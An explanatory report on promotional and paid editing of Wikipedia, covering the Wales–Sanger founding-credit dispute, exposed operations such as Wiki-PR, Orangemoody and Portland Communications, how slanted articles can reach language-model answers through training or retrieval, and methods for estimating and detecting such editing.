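# Promotional editing of Wikipedia and what language models say about who deserves credit

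## How an edit to an encyclopedia can reach a model's answer

Promotional editing means editing a reference source to make a person, group, product or idea look better. The editor may be the subject, a paid agent or an admirer. This report focuses on Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can change. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on Wikipedia articles, and many chatbots also look articles up while answering. An edit that moves credit for a discovery or a company from one person to another may therefore affect what a chatbot tells people who never opened the article. An early and well-documented dispute of this kind is over who founded Wikipedia.

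### The founders of Wikipedia

Jimmy Wales ran a web company called Bomis. In 2000 he hired Larry Sanger, who was finishing a doctorate in philosophy, to edit Nupedia, a free encyclopedia in which experts reviewed every article. Nupedia produced articles slowly. In January 2001 the two men started Wikipedia alongside it, on a wiki (a website whose visitors can change its pages). Sanger organised the new project until Bomis laid him off in early 2002.

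In *Wikipedia Founder Looks Out for Number 1* (December 2005), the technology writer Rogers Cadenhead examined the public log of edits to Wales's Wikipedia biography. He found 18 changes from Wales's own account, seven of them to sentences that credited Sanger as a co-founder. On 28 October Wales changed "Wales and Sanger set up Wikipedia" to "Wales set up Wikipedia". Other editors kept putting Sanger back, and Wales made the change again later that day, on 9 November and on 1 December. On 2 December he rewrote a sentence to credit Jeremy Rosenfeld, a Bomis employee, instead of Sanger with the idea of using a wiki. He also changed the credit for the name "Wikipedia" from Rosenfeld to Sanger.

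That last change is hard to explain as pure self-promotion. Wales told Wired News that he had corrected facts and given a more rounded version of events, but he also said, "I wish I hadn't done it. It's in poor taste." The privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes the interview in *Wikipedia and Anonymity*, and BetaNews' *Wikipedia Credibility Under Fire Again* (2005) includes the same expression of regret. Wales had been less apologetic on the biography's discussion page, where he wrote "I was there, and I know the history" and added that Sanger had worked under his direct supervision throughout. Sanger accused him of trying to rewrite history.

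Some of the other edits are easier to classify. Bomis had run a subscription site with nude pictures, and Wales changed "softcore pornography section" to "adult content section". When someone undid the change, he restored it and asked editors not to reverse it again without consulting him. Wales argued that "adult content" was the correct term. That may be so, but it was also more favorable to Bomis.

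The documents on Wikipedia's founding favour Sanger more than Wales's edits did. Wikipedia's first press release, in January 2002, described both men as founders. In *Is Larry Sanger the co-founder of Wikipedia?*, Smallbones (2026) discounts the release because Sanger appears to have written it alone, but also warns that the edit records from 2002 are incomplete. This objection does not apply to two later statements that came from Wales. According to evidence Sanger has collected in *My role in Wikipedia (links)*, Wales introduced himself to a mailing list in August 2002 as "co-founder of Nupedia and Wikipedia". In January 2003, when Sanger had been gone for most of a year, Wales posted a press release that described both men as founders.

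Smallbones nevertheless thinks the claim dubious, and can point to Sanger's own 2005 memoir. Sanger wrote that the idea of an open, collaborative encyclopedia was "entirely Jimmy's" and that he was "merely a grateful employee", though the memoir also uses "co-founder" four times. Smallbones applies a test from business, in which a founder puts in money or unpaid work before the legal entity exists, keeps a stake or an office in it afterwards, and has the final say. Sanger did none of these. Sanger's answer, from 2009, was that "founder" has a second sense for communities and movements, where it means the people whose personal influence got them going. Smallbones calls this usage idiosyncratic, but it seems fairly ordinary, and the business test is an awkward fit for a volunteer project that had no legal entity of its own until 2003. The record does show that Wales accepted the shared title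 for at least two years, and most of the remaining dispute was about the word "founder".

The 2005 edits did not last. Time later found that the article on Wikipedia's origins flatly named Sanger and Wales as the founders. Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) reported in *An exclusive club* that Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger from the site in June 2026 over a separate matter. He had urged his followers on X to come and support a proposal of his, which Wikipedians call canvassing.

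### Rules, and what sits behind a page

*Jimmy Wales edits own Wikipedia biography* (2005), an item in the Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write, reported that Wales had gone against the site's guideline on autobiographies. Guidelines allow exceptions, so he had not broken an absolute prohibition. A few of Wikipedia's rules show what an editor with a stake in the subject can and cannot get away with.

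Neutral point of view is Wikipedia's central content policy. An article has to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors call this "due weight", and it doesn't depend on how many editors hold a view or how forcefully they argue for it. Editors should describe a dispute without taking sides and attribute a seriously contested assertion to whoever makes it. By this standard, "Wales set up Wikipedia" was a poor sentence in 2005, since published sources disagreed.

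Verifiability means that readers must be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. An active editor, writing in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), describes a norm of citing one for nearly every sentence. A firsthand account therefore carries little weight by itself, even if it is true. Solove noted that if the people involved cannot edit, the encyclopedia loses some of its best-informed contributors. Both rules also leave the question of credit to the press and scholarship, so someone who gets a version of events into enough newspapers can later cite them. Sanger complained of this problem, saying that from 2004 Wales was leaving him out of the story he told journalists.

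A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or professional tie between an editor and the subject of the page. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline uses the term to describe a situation, not to judge the editor's honesty, and it strongly discourages such editing without banning it. Wales had a conflict of interest in editing his own biography, whatever his motives. Sanger later alleged a financial motive, since Wales had started a company, Wikia, in 2004 and stood to gain from being seen as the brains behind Wikipedia. Edit logs can't settle whether that was his motive.

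Paid editors face a stricter rule. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, changed its terms of use to require them to disclose their "employer, client, and affiliation", as The Register's *Wikipedia insists paid editors reveal their bits in public* (2014) reported. They can do so in places such as their user page or the article's discussion page. Editing for pay without this disclosure is called undisclosed paid editing. The Signpost (2014) expected the foundation to enforce the clause selectively, because its wording was broad enough to catch well-meaning people. A paid editor can disclose the tie and still write flattering prose, because the rule leaves the text itself to other editors.

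Every article also has some machinery behind it:

- The revision history is a log of every saved version, with the account, the time and the exact change. Anyone can read it, and any editor can bring back an earlier version. Cadenhead's whole report came out of one such log.
- The talk page is a discussion page attached to the article, where editors argue over wording and sources.
- Maintenance notices are banners that editors place on an article to warn of a problem: missing sources, say, or prose that reads like an advertisement, or a contributor who seems closely connected to the subject.

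None of these is infallible. The history shows which account made an edit, but not who was using it. Wales was easy to catch because he edited as "Jimbo Wales". If he had used a sockpuppet (one of several accounts that one person runs while posing as different people), Cadenhead would have seen the same seven changes without Wales's name on them. A banner records an editor's suspicion, which may be wrong, and an article without a banner may not have been checked.

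Developers who prepare Wikipedia for training usually keep the prose of one version of each article and drop the edit history and discussion. In November 2005, a suspicious reader could open an article's history and see a founder and his volunteers undoing each other's edits. A copy of the article's prose made at the time would have held only one version of the disputed sentence, with no sign that anyone objected.

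### Why credit is hard to settle

Credit is contested when people still disagree about who invented, discovered, founded or first published something. They can disagree even when all the evidence is known, because different people may have had the idea first, published it first, built the first working version and popularised it.

Credit for Wikipedia's own origins can be divided among several people. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, proposed a free universal encyclopedia in 1998, before Wales had the idea of Nupedia. Ward Cunningham invented the wiki. Either Sanger had the idea of putting an encyclopedia on one, after his friend Ben Kovitz explained wikis to him, or Wales had already heard the idea from Rosenfeld, as Wales has maintained. Sanger chose the name, wrote the first introductory pages and recruited the first contributors, while Bomis paid his salary. Wales then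 promoted the project and was its public face for two decades. In 2009 Wales said that the community, rather than he or Sanger, had made Wikipedia.

Suppose one article states that Wales conceived an open encyclopedia and paid for it, and another states that Sanger proposed the wiki, named it and led it through its first year. Neither statement is false, but someone who reads only one of them will probably credit Wikipedia's creation to the man it mentions. Verbs like "founded", "created" and "set up" cause much of the trouble because each can refer to any of these roles.

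A more workable unit is the credit claim: one checkable statement that a named person did a named thing at a given time. "Sanger coined the name Wikipedia in January 2001" is a credit claim, and a document could refute it. "Sanger is a founder of Wikipedia" becomes one only after somebody fixes what a founder is. Wales's edits of 2 December mostly dealt in claims of the checkable sort. His repeated edit to "set up" did not, which may be why it went back and forth for five weeks. (The argument over who deserves credit for neural-network methods has the same structure, with far more papers in it.)

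Even when credit is split into separate claims, an article can be accurate line by line and still leave out the person who did most of the work. Reputational distortion here means a gap between the credit or blame a model assigns and what the independent evidence supports. Giving Sanger too much credit would count as distortion just as much as giving him too little.

### From the page to the answer

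A language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment, or token. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers in the model, called weights.

Pretraining sets the model's weights. Developers run a huge collection of text through the model and, at each position, adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They minimise the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t and the tokens before it are the context. Suppose the words "Wikipedia was founded by" occur 100 times in the collection, followed 70 times by Jimmy Wales alone and 30 times by Wales and Larry Sanger. Considering only those sentences, the sum is smallest when the model gives the first continuation a probability of 0.7 and the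 second 0.3. Real training is much messier, because wordings vary, developers give some sources (often including Wikipedia) more influence than their size alone would, and the model applies patterns from one sentence to another. Still, conflicting pages leave a mixture of tendencies in the weights, with no record of which pages produced them.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of material, such as example conversations and ratings of the model's answers. It turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and it strongly affects how those answers are presented. Two models with the same pretraining could differ in whether they name one founder, name two, or describe a dispute, because their developers rewarded different habits.

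In retrieval, the system around the model searches for documents when a question comes in and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers. This does not change the model's weights. A closed-book answer is based only on the weights.

An edit to an article can reach a model's answer through the model's weights or through retrieval. To reach the weights, the edited article must first be copied by the developer or by a third party whose collection the developer uses. The developer then filters the copies, trains a model, fine-tunes it and releases it. This commonly takes months, and the released weights don't change until the developer trains them further or replaces the model. With retrieval, the edit only needs to be live, or in the search engine's stored copy, when somebody asks a question. This can happen within hours, and an editor who undoes the change can remove it from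 later answers about as fast.

Other editors reversed Wales's first edit of 28 October 2005 within the day. If chatbots with retrieval had existed then, some users might have received the shortened sentence during those few hours. The sentence would have entered a training collection only if somebody had copied the page in that time, but it would then have stayed there even after the reversal.

It would still have been one sentence among many about a famous website, and presumably would have had little effect. Edits about more obscure subjects are more worrying. The Techdirt writer observes that editors do not consistently watch Wikipedia's second-tier articles closely, and reports repairing flattering ones on wealthy businessmen and Balkan politicians. Such subjects probably also have fewer independent pages elsewhere to outweigh a slanted one. If so, promotional editing is most likely to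 reach a model's answers on the subjects where an auditor has the fewest sources to check them against.

### What it means for a model to "believe" something

"Model belief" is technical shorthand for the answer a model gives consistently across wordings and contexts, and implies nothing about inner experience. An auditor can measure it by putting N versions of a question to the model and calculating the share of answers that assert a particular credit claim. The versions should include open questions ("Who started Wikipedia?"), pointed ones ("Was Larry Sanger a founder?") and requests where credit comes up in passing, such as a short history of the site. If the share clears a threshold that the auditor set beforehand, such as 90 per cent, the model has that belief. If the model names Wales alone for half of the wordings and both Wales and Sanger for the rest, it has no belief on the point,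 and quoting any single answer as the model's consistent answer would be misleading.

The auditor has to measure once with retrieval on and once with it off, because a model may give both names without retrieval but only one after fetching a recently edited page. The remedy depends on whether retrieval caused the omission.

Researchers have given very unequal attention to three questions: how much promotional editing there is, how it affects models, and what can detect or correct it. They can count suspicious edits and measure a model's answers, but few studies have followed an edit from the page to the answer, so much of what people say about that path is still inference.

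## Estimating how much of Wikipedia is written by interested parties

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of Wikipedia is written by people with a stake in the subject. The evidence is a few large operations that volunteers or journalists exposed, a handful of studies that start from a defined group of pages, and guesses by people in the trade. The numbers for the exposed operations are large, but they are not an estimate of the whole.

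### Three exposed operations

Wiki-PR, an American company that opened in February 2011, wrote Wikipedia articles for businesses and individuals for a fee. The ed17 (2013) reported in *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* that Wikipedia's volunteers had tied 323 accounts to the company and suspected another 84. The company had created, edited or maintained several thousand articles. An article cost about $500 in 2011 and $2,000 or more in 2013. For another $99 a month, Wiki-PR would police other people's changes to the article.

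These counts are less certain than they look. Twelve days after that report, Sue Gardner, who then ran the Wikimedia Foundation, said that editors had blocked or banned more than 250 accounts. Her full statement is in Price (2013), *Wikimedia Foundation Executive Director Releases Response to Reports of Paid Advocacy Editing*. Identifying an account and blocking it are separate steps, so the two figures needn't conflict. The larger claims are more doubtful. Wiki-PR advertised that it managed pages for over 12,000 people and companies, and an anonymous source close to the investigation told The ed17 that 12,000 articles or more might be involved. Because the same number is used for both clients and articles, it seems possible that the source was repeating the company's advertising.

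The inquiry began with the odd behaviour of one account, Morning277, and took volunteers about a year, according to Vice's *Is Wikipedia for Sale*. One clue, the Washington Times (2013) reported, was that accounts supposedly belonging to strangers kept working on the same articles without ever using the talk pages. Wiki-PR had made detection hard by using freelancers who connected from many places and by changing internet addresses often. Its writers also created articles in a user's personal space before moving them into the encyclopedia, which kept the articles out of the feed that volunteers check for new pages.

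Volunteers deleted many of the articles because the subjects were too minor for an encyclopedia. Some references were also misleading. At least one link to a site where CNN or Yahoo published stories from the public had a label that made it look like CNN's or Yahoo's own reporting. Simon Owens of the Daily Dot, who broke the story, emailed a few dozen companies whose articles came from these accounts. Four replied, all saying they had hired Wiki-PR. Clients told him they had not known that Wiki-PR was breaking Wikipedia's rules.

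In 2015 volunteers broke up another network, known as Orangemoody. They blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles the accounts had created, according to *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015). Most of the articles promoted businesses, businesspeople or artists, and the Wikimedia Foundation complained of biased information, unattributed material and possible copyright violations. The edits were similar enough for volunteers to connect the accounts, according to VentureBeat's *Wikipedia blocks hundreds of promotional sockpuppet user accounts*.

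Orangemoody had more accounts than Wiki-PR but probably far fewer articles. Orangemoody had about one deleted article for every two accounts, while Wiki-PR may have produced ten articles per account, if "several thousand" means about three thousand. The comparison is rough because Orangemoody's count of 210 deleted articles excludes any edits to existing articles. Still, the number of sockpuppets is clearly a poor guide to the amount of text.

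The most recent of the three cases involves few accounts and well-known pages. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, published in January 2026, the public relations firm Portland Communications hired middlemen to alter articles about its clients. Portland had been caught editing Wikipedia before and wanted to keep its name off the work. The investigation connected 26 accounts to one middleman, Web3 Consulting, and the edits allegedly ran from 2016 to 2024. The reporters talked to six former Portland employees who had been involved in some of the work, then examined the edits themselves.

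Qatar was the main client, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote in March. It faced heavy criticism over the deaths of migrant workers building stadiums for the 2022 World Cup. According to the Bureau, the edits added caveats to negative coverage or put it below more favourable material, and they obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. The Bureau wrote that the other work was for a factional Libyan government and a struggling billion-dollar philanthropy project. Portland denies the allegations. The Bureau said neither the firm nor Qatar responded when it contacted them.

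### Why these cases give a minimum

Each of these operations was exposed for different reasons. Wiki-PR had disgruntled staff and sent thousands of unsolicited sales emails, one of which somebody posted on Wikipedia a year before the exposure. The Orangemoody accounts repeated themselves. The Portland story depended on former employees willing to talk in a trade where strict non-disclosure agreements are normal, and finding them took months. It presumably helped that the firm's founder, Tim Allan, was the British prime minister's communications chief. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* recounts that he resigned from that post in February 2026.

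The operations that people catch tend to be large, repetitive, careless with staff or politically interesting. An employee who touches up their employer's article twice a year from a new account fits none of these descriptions. Alberto Fittarelli of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, thinks professionals know this. In the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he says that blatant changes are easy to spot, while small ones are convincing because people hardly notice them. If he is right, the exposed cases overrepresent the clumsier operations.

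The Orangemoody and Wiki-PR cases set a minimum on how much undisclosed paid editing people have attempted, but not on how much of it readers see today, because volunteers deleted the 210 Orangemoody articles and many of Wiki-PR's. There could be almost no text left from either operation.

Dividing by the size of Wikipedia doesn't help much either, because most articles are about things like villages, beetles and football seasons, which no agency is paid to edit. The English edition had a little over four million articles in 2013, so 3,000 Wiki-PR articles would have been less than 0.1 per cent of them, and 12,000 about 0.3 per cent. The share must have been higher among articles on mid-sized companies and their executives, but nobody has worked out how much higher.

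### Members of parliament and their biographies

A better approach is to start with a list of pages chosen without regard to who got caught. In *Political Advertising on the Wikipedia Marketplace of Information*, Göbel and Munzert (2018) studied the German Wikipedia biographies of all 1,100 people who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, during three terms. They downloaded every page's edit history from September 2005 to November 2015, 108,775 edits in all, and searched for internet addresses belonging to the parliament's network. They could do this from public records because Wikipedia published the address of anyone who edited without registering.

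They found 2,365 edits from the network, or 2.2 per cent of the total. The share barely changed over the three terms (2.3, 2.1 and 2.1 per cent). These edits reached the pages of 51 per cent of the members. Most of those pages got only a few of them, and the most on any one page was 55.

This is a real rate, because the numerator and denominator come from the same population, but it measures all editing from parliament. The rate of promotional editing could be higher or lower. Some of the 2,365 edits fixed a typo or a tense, but the method also misses everyone who logged in to an account, worked from home or hired an agency, and the researchers couldn't tell how many people that was. They also couldn't distinguish a member's edits from those of the member's staff. They think few of the edits came from political rivals, because hardly any added negative information.

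Göbel and Munzert read a small part of the edits to see what people were changing, and sorted them into seven types:

- trivial corrections
- private details likely to win sympathy, such as a Bavarian politician's childhood on a farm with a butchery and an inn
- changes to the account of someone's education or career
- links to campaign pages
- successes, such as a good election result
- kinder wording (one edit changed "failed" to "achieved")
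- removal of awkward facts, in one case a reference to a record with the Stasi, the East German secret police

Six of the seven can serve self-promotion, but no representative sample was coded, so this doesn't show that six-sevenths of the edits were promotional. The true share could be well under half.

The researchers had expected more editing from parliament before elections. Over the ten years they mostly found a small, steady number of edits, with some clustering in the week of the 2013 election. Members who had won a district were somewhat more likely to have their pages edited from the parliamentary network than members who had entered through a party list. This fits a desire for re-election, since district members depend more on their personal reputation, but the researchers can't rule out vanity. A follow-on project at MZES, a research centre in Mannheim, was set up to trace such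 edits in Germany, Belgium and the United States under the name *Cloaked Campaigning*.

### Companies

For companies the evidence is much thinner. In 2007 Virgil Griffith built WikiScanner, a searchable database that matched unregistered edits to the organisations whose networks they came from. Most of the edits it found were minor or harmless, according to doc.surf's *Conflict of interest editing on Wikipedia*, which is a copy of Wikipedia's own article on the subject and so not a fully independent source. Like the Bundestag study, WikiScanner missed edits made from registered accounts, and the companies with most to hide had a good reason to register once it became famous.

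According to *Scandals Erased, Editors Paid* (2025), a more recent investigation by Law.com found that some big law firms pay editors, break Wikipedia's rules (knowingly or not) and remove controversies from their pages. "Some" could mean three firms or most of them. With a count of the firms examined and the firms with such edits, this would be the closest thing to the Bundestag study for companies.

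Other estimates come from insiders. David King, a consultant who advises brands on Wikipedia, told Digiday that companies themselves write "a very large portion" of company pages, and that about three-quarters of corporate participation isn't necessarily in Wikipedia's interest. King probably sees more of this than most people, but brands that hire a Wikipedia consultant are an unusual group, and the 75 per cent appears to be his impression rather than a measurement. It also concerns the quality of companies' participation, so it can't be quoted as the share of pages that companies wrote.

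### Fans, nations and enemies

Much promotional editing is unpaid. Fans inflate record sales, and patriotic editors claim for their own country an inventor who was born in one place, worked in another and held a passport from a third. Such disputes are familiar on talk pages, but the evidence on how common they are seems to be anecdotal, so it's impossible to say whether enthusiasts do more promotional editing than agencies. Inflated sales would be fairly easy to measure. An auditor could draw a random list of artists, compare the sales figure in each article with certified sales, and look up which accounts raised it. Nationality claims are harder to check because there is often no correct answer to compare them with.

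Editing for a cause overlaps with promotional editing. Some animal-welfare advocates have added factual material to more than a hundred articles. Accurate additions can still give a topic more weight than its sources do.

Claims about national and political editing have been far more forceful. Toby Dershowitz and Ashley Rindsberg work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington organisation that Bri and Kolbe (2026), in *Who won a 14th century battle*, call a pro-Israel lobbying group. (Bri and Kolbe write for the Signpost, whose contributors have a stake in Wikipedia's reputation.) In The Cipher Brief's *How Anonymous Wikipedia Editors Influence Global Narratives* (2026), Dershowitz and Rindsberg argue that Wikipedia presents Qatar-funded Al Jazeera as an ordinary news organisation when it is an instrument of the Qatari state. They point out that the US Justice Department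 considers the network "controlled and funded" by Qatar's government and has ordered its American digital outlet to register as a foreign agent. They also allege "citogenesis", in which the press repeats a statement from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites the press as the source.

The disputed wording says that Al Jazeera is Qatari and that Qatar's government provides most of its money. The disagreement is about emphasis, particularly whether "news media organization" is a fair label, which is a legitimate question of due weight. The further claim in The Cipher Brief, that the picture is "not an accident", is about editors' motives, which the wording of a Wikipedia article can't establish. Portland's alleged work for Qatar makes the suspicion less far-fetched, but the firm's former employees were talking about the article on Qatar itself.

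Accusations also come from opposing sides. Lir (2026), in *Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning*, published by an Israeli security institute, describes a coordinated network of editors hostile to Israel. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) alleges twenty years of attacks on Wikipedia from the other side, including pressure on its editors. Both could be partly right, but examples picked by an advocate are no substitute for a random sample of pages.

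Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which rules on editors' conduct, sanctioned a number of people who had made thousands of edits about Israel and Palestine. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, later reported that a high proportion of edits by banned editors were still in place after nearly two years. The Signpost's *Disinformation report* asks in response whether the edits needed cleaning up at all. It's a fair question, since the committee punishes behaviour, and an editor can behave badly while adding accurate text. Edit survival is also an ambiguous measure, because other editors may have checked the text and agreed with it, or nobody may have looked.

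Hostile editing is meant to make the subject look worse. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Inauthentic Editing* examines one case in detail, the deceptive editing of rival politicians' pages around the 2020 election in British Columbia. Above the Law, a legal news site, found a 2008 edit that had briefly put a paragraph on sex scandals near the top of the article on the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. These individual cases don't show how common hostile editing is.

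The closest thing to a measurement is a 2015 study by Kalla and Aronow, cited by Göbel and Munzert. It found that negative facts about active politicians are more likely to be removed than positive ones, and are removed faster than negative facts about inactive or dead politicians. Interested editors could produce this pattern, but Wikipedia also tells all editors to immediately remove poorly sourced negative claims about living people, which would explain at least part of it.

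### The answer depends on the denominator

Estimates of how much interested parties write depend on the denominator. In the Bundestag study, parliament's network produced 2.2 per cent of the edits but touched 51 per cent of the biographies, a more than twentyfold difference.

Suppose an encyclopedia has 10,000 articles about companies. Interested parties have made 6,000 promotional edits to them, and other editors have reversed 4,000 of those edits. These numbers are invented.

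| What the auditor counts (invented numbers) | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that ever received such an edit | 1,500 | 10,000 articles | 15% |
| Such edits among all edits | 6,000 | 1,000,000 edits | 0.6% |
| Articles that still contain the promotional text | 700 | 10,000 articles | 7% |
| Promotional words in current versions | 240,000 | 8,000,000 words | 3% |
| Monthly views of articles that still contain it | 500,000 | 50,000,000 views | 1% |

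A critic of Wikipedia could truthfully quote 15 per cent and a defender 0.6 per cent. The share of page views is low here because the affected articles are obscure. If Portland-style edits to widely read pages were the main problem, the last row could easily be the largest.

The right row depends on the purpose. Words are the natural unit for questions about training, since developers train models on text regardless of how many people read it. Page views are probably a better guide for answers that use retrieval, because they roughly reflect what people ask about. Neither average helps much with a single company. If the 700 affected articles are of average length, promotional text makes up about 43 per cent of their words, and a model that looks up one of them will get a heavily slanted page.

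### A sampling design that would give a rate

An auditor would first choose a population and a date, such as every English Wikipedia article about a company on 1 January. A simple random sample would work but would contain mostly pages with little activity. It is more efficient to divide the articles into strata, perhaps by page views and number of regular editors, and to sample more heavily where problems seem likely. The overall estimate is Σ W_h p_h, where W_h is stratum h's share of all articles and p_h is the rate in that stratum's sample. The weights stop the heavily sampled strata from inflating the result. If the true rate were 2 per cent, a simple random sample would need about 3,000 articles to estimate it to within half a percentage point at 95 per cent confidence.

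For each sampled article, the auditor traces every sentence in the current version to the edit that introduced it. There are then two separate judgements to make, preferably by different people:

1. Reviewers who can't see the account names compare the sentence with independent sources and decide whether it is promotional.
2. Investigators who haven't seen that verdict look for a tie between the editor and the subject, and record it as disclosed, strongly indicated or not found.

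The auditor judges authorship and tone separately, because an employee can write a neutral sentence and a stranger can write a gushing one, and counts only sentences that are both promotional and written by an interested party. Surviving sentences are not enough, because the most important edit to an article may have deleted text or moved a paragraph to where few people read. The auditor also needs a random sample of past edits, including those that other editors reversed, to estimate how often interested parties attempt promotional edits and how long those edits last.

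The reviewers will make mistakes, and with a rare behaviour small error rates matter a great deal. Suppose they flag a share q of the articles. Let s be the share of truly affected articles that they catch and c the share of clean articles that they correctly clear. The true rate is then

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With invented values of q = 8 per cent, s = 60 per cent and c = 97 per cent, the true rate is 8.8 per cent. The true rate falls to 5.5 per cent if c is 95 per cent, and to zero if c is 92 per cent, because false alarms would then account for every flag. Software that flags promotional prose could save a lot of reading, but its results would need the same correction for errors.

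Estimating s is the hardest part. The obvious test cases are accounts from exposed operations and paid editors who disclose, and reviewers will probably do better on these than on skilled editors who haven't been caught or disclosed their work. The estimate of s would then be too high and the corrected rate too low.

One way round this is to ask the companies. Owens got only four replies from a few dozen emails, which suggests that a direct question won't get far, but survey researchers have a method for embarrassing questions called randomised response. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If λ is the share of "yes" answers, the true share is estimated as 2λ − 1. With 560 "yes" answers from 1,000 companies (again, invented figures), the estimate would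 be 12 per cent, give or take about 6 points. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise. Companies also can't report what they don't know, and Wiki-PR's clients said they were unaware of how the firm worked.

### The case for worrying less

In March 2026 an account on X cited the Portland investigation as proof that Wikipedia was thoroughly corrupt, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival encyclopedia called Grokipedia, reposted it approvingly. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism called this "a complete distortion". It said its reporting had shown how difficult covert paid editing is, and quoted its reporter Claire Wilmot: "it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia." This is an important concession because the Bureau uncovered the case. The extent of Wiki-PR's disguises supports it, since a firm that could post what it liked would not have needed them.

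The remark seems to conflict slightly with the January newsletter, in which the Bureau said of subtle changes that "they can get away with them". The two statements are compatible if misinformation means false statements. Editors can challenge a false claim by asking for a source, but moving a true but damaging paragraph down the page leaves nothing false to challenge. Most of what the Bureau described in Qatar's case was of this second kind. Wikipedia's defences may therefore work well against fabrication but rather poorly against rearrangement. Nobody knows how poorly, because that depends on how long such edits last, and Göbel and Munzert left the question of how long the Bundestag edits lasted to future research.

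Interested parties also correct real errors. Some of the Bundestag edits did only that, and Cravath would have had an understandable reason to want the 2008 paragraph removed. King, though pessimistic about corporate editing, argued that a company should be able to question an unfairly negative article and propose changes. This can be difficult in practice. HJ Mitchell, a Wikipedia editor who commented under the report by The ed17, called Wiki-PR's conduct disgraceful but a symptom of a wider problem. He said that the queue for new articles had a terrible backlog, reviewers rejected acceptable drafts, and people with a conflict of interest got a link to the rules instead of a conversation. On that view, some undisclosed editing comes from people who would have used an honest route if a workable one had existed.

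This is another reason for an auditor to judge the text of an edit separately from the editor's tie to the subject. If a study counted every edit by an interested party as promotion, correcting a misspelt party name would count the same as removing a Stasi record.

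## Detecting promotional edits and the editors behind them

Volunteers needed about a year to trace Wiki-PR's accounts by hand. Software can process edit logs much faster, but it has the same evidence: the wording of an edit, the editor's behaviour, and the network of accounts and articles connected to the edit.

### Wording, behaviour and networks

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three with practice cases for web agents, which are language models that can open pages and act on what they find. The articles are real, but the researchers made up the editors and fictionalised some details, so the cases aren't evidence about the companies they name.

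In one case, the article on Krka, a Slovenian drug company, states that a regulator fined the company €4 million and that the European Commission opened a review. An editor changes the fine to "a negotiated agreement" about distribution practices, deletes the mention of the review, and describes the change in the edit summary as neutralising the tone. The new wording is bland, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing it with the old version.

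The same editor's editing history is also suspicious. The account is two years old and has made 142 edits, 85 per cent of them to articles about the drug industry. That is consistent with the account belonging to an employee or a hired agent, though a retired pharmacist could have the same record.

The network example concerns Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where an explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Within seven hours, three accounts each add the claim that later research has moved the blame from the platform's operator to the industry as a whole. None cites a source, and two of the accounts are less than a month old and have edited little else. One such edit could be an honest mistake, but three so close together look organised.

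Wording can help show whether a text is promotional, and editors' behaviour and networks can help show who wrote it, but none of these shows that anyone was paid. A small group of trusted volunteers can also compare the IP addresses that accounts use, which outside auditors can't see.

### A classifier trained on known paid editors

The usual starting point for automatic detection is *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia* by Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020), who trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to score new ones. The positive examples were articles created by accounts that Wikipedia had already identified as undisclosed paid editors, and the comparison articles came from editors with no such record.

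The classifier used simple features such as an article's length, its number of references and images, and the age of the account that created it. For editors, the features included the typical size of an edit, the time between edits, and the share of edits that changed fewer than ten bytes. Tiny edits matter because a new account on English Wikipedia needs ten edits and four days before it can publish an article directly. Paid editors often made about ten trivial changes and then posted a finished article.

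The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.98 and an average precision of 0.91 for articles, and 0.94 and 0.92 for editors. It also outperformed ORES, the system Wikipedia then used to score damaging edits.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen paid article a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

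Average precision emphasizes the top of a list of articles sorted from most to least suspicious. At each paid article, the calculation takes the share of articles up to that point in the list that were paid, and average precision is the mean of those shares. If five articles come out in the order paid, ordinary, paid, ordinary, ordinary, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is 0.83. AUROC happens to be 0.83 as well, because the detector ranks five of the six pairs of paid and ordinary articles correctly.

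Replacing each ordinary article with ten similar ones leaves AUROC at 0.83, but it moves the second paid article to twelfth on the list and lowers average precision to 0.58. Average precision falls because there are more ordinary articles to misrank, even though the detector is no worse than before.

This is why the 0.91 wouldn't hold for all of Wikipedia, where paid articles are presumably much rarer than in the researchers' collection. If paid editors made up a larger share of the editor classifier's test data, this may also explain why it had a slightly higher average precision than the article classifier despite a lower AUROC. There seems to be no published test of the classifier on paid editors exposed since 2020, and most later work has been about wording.

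### Base rates

The share of articles that are really promotional is called the base rate, and it can matter more than the quality of the detector. Consider a detector that catches 90 per cent of promotional articles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

| Per 10,000 articles | A fifth are promotional | One in a hundred is promotional |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional articles | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
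| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 15% |

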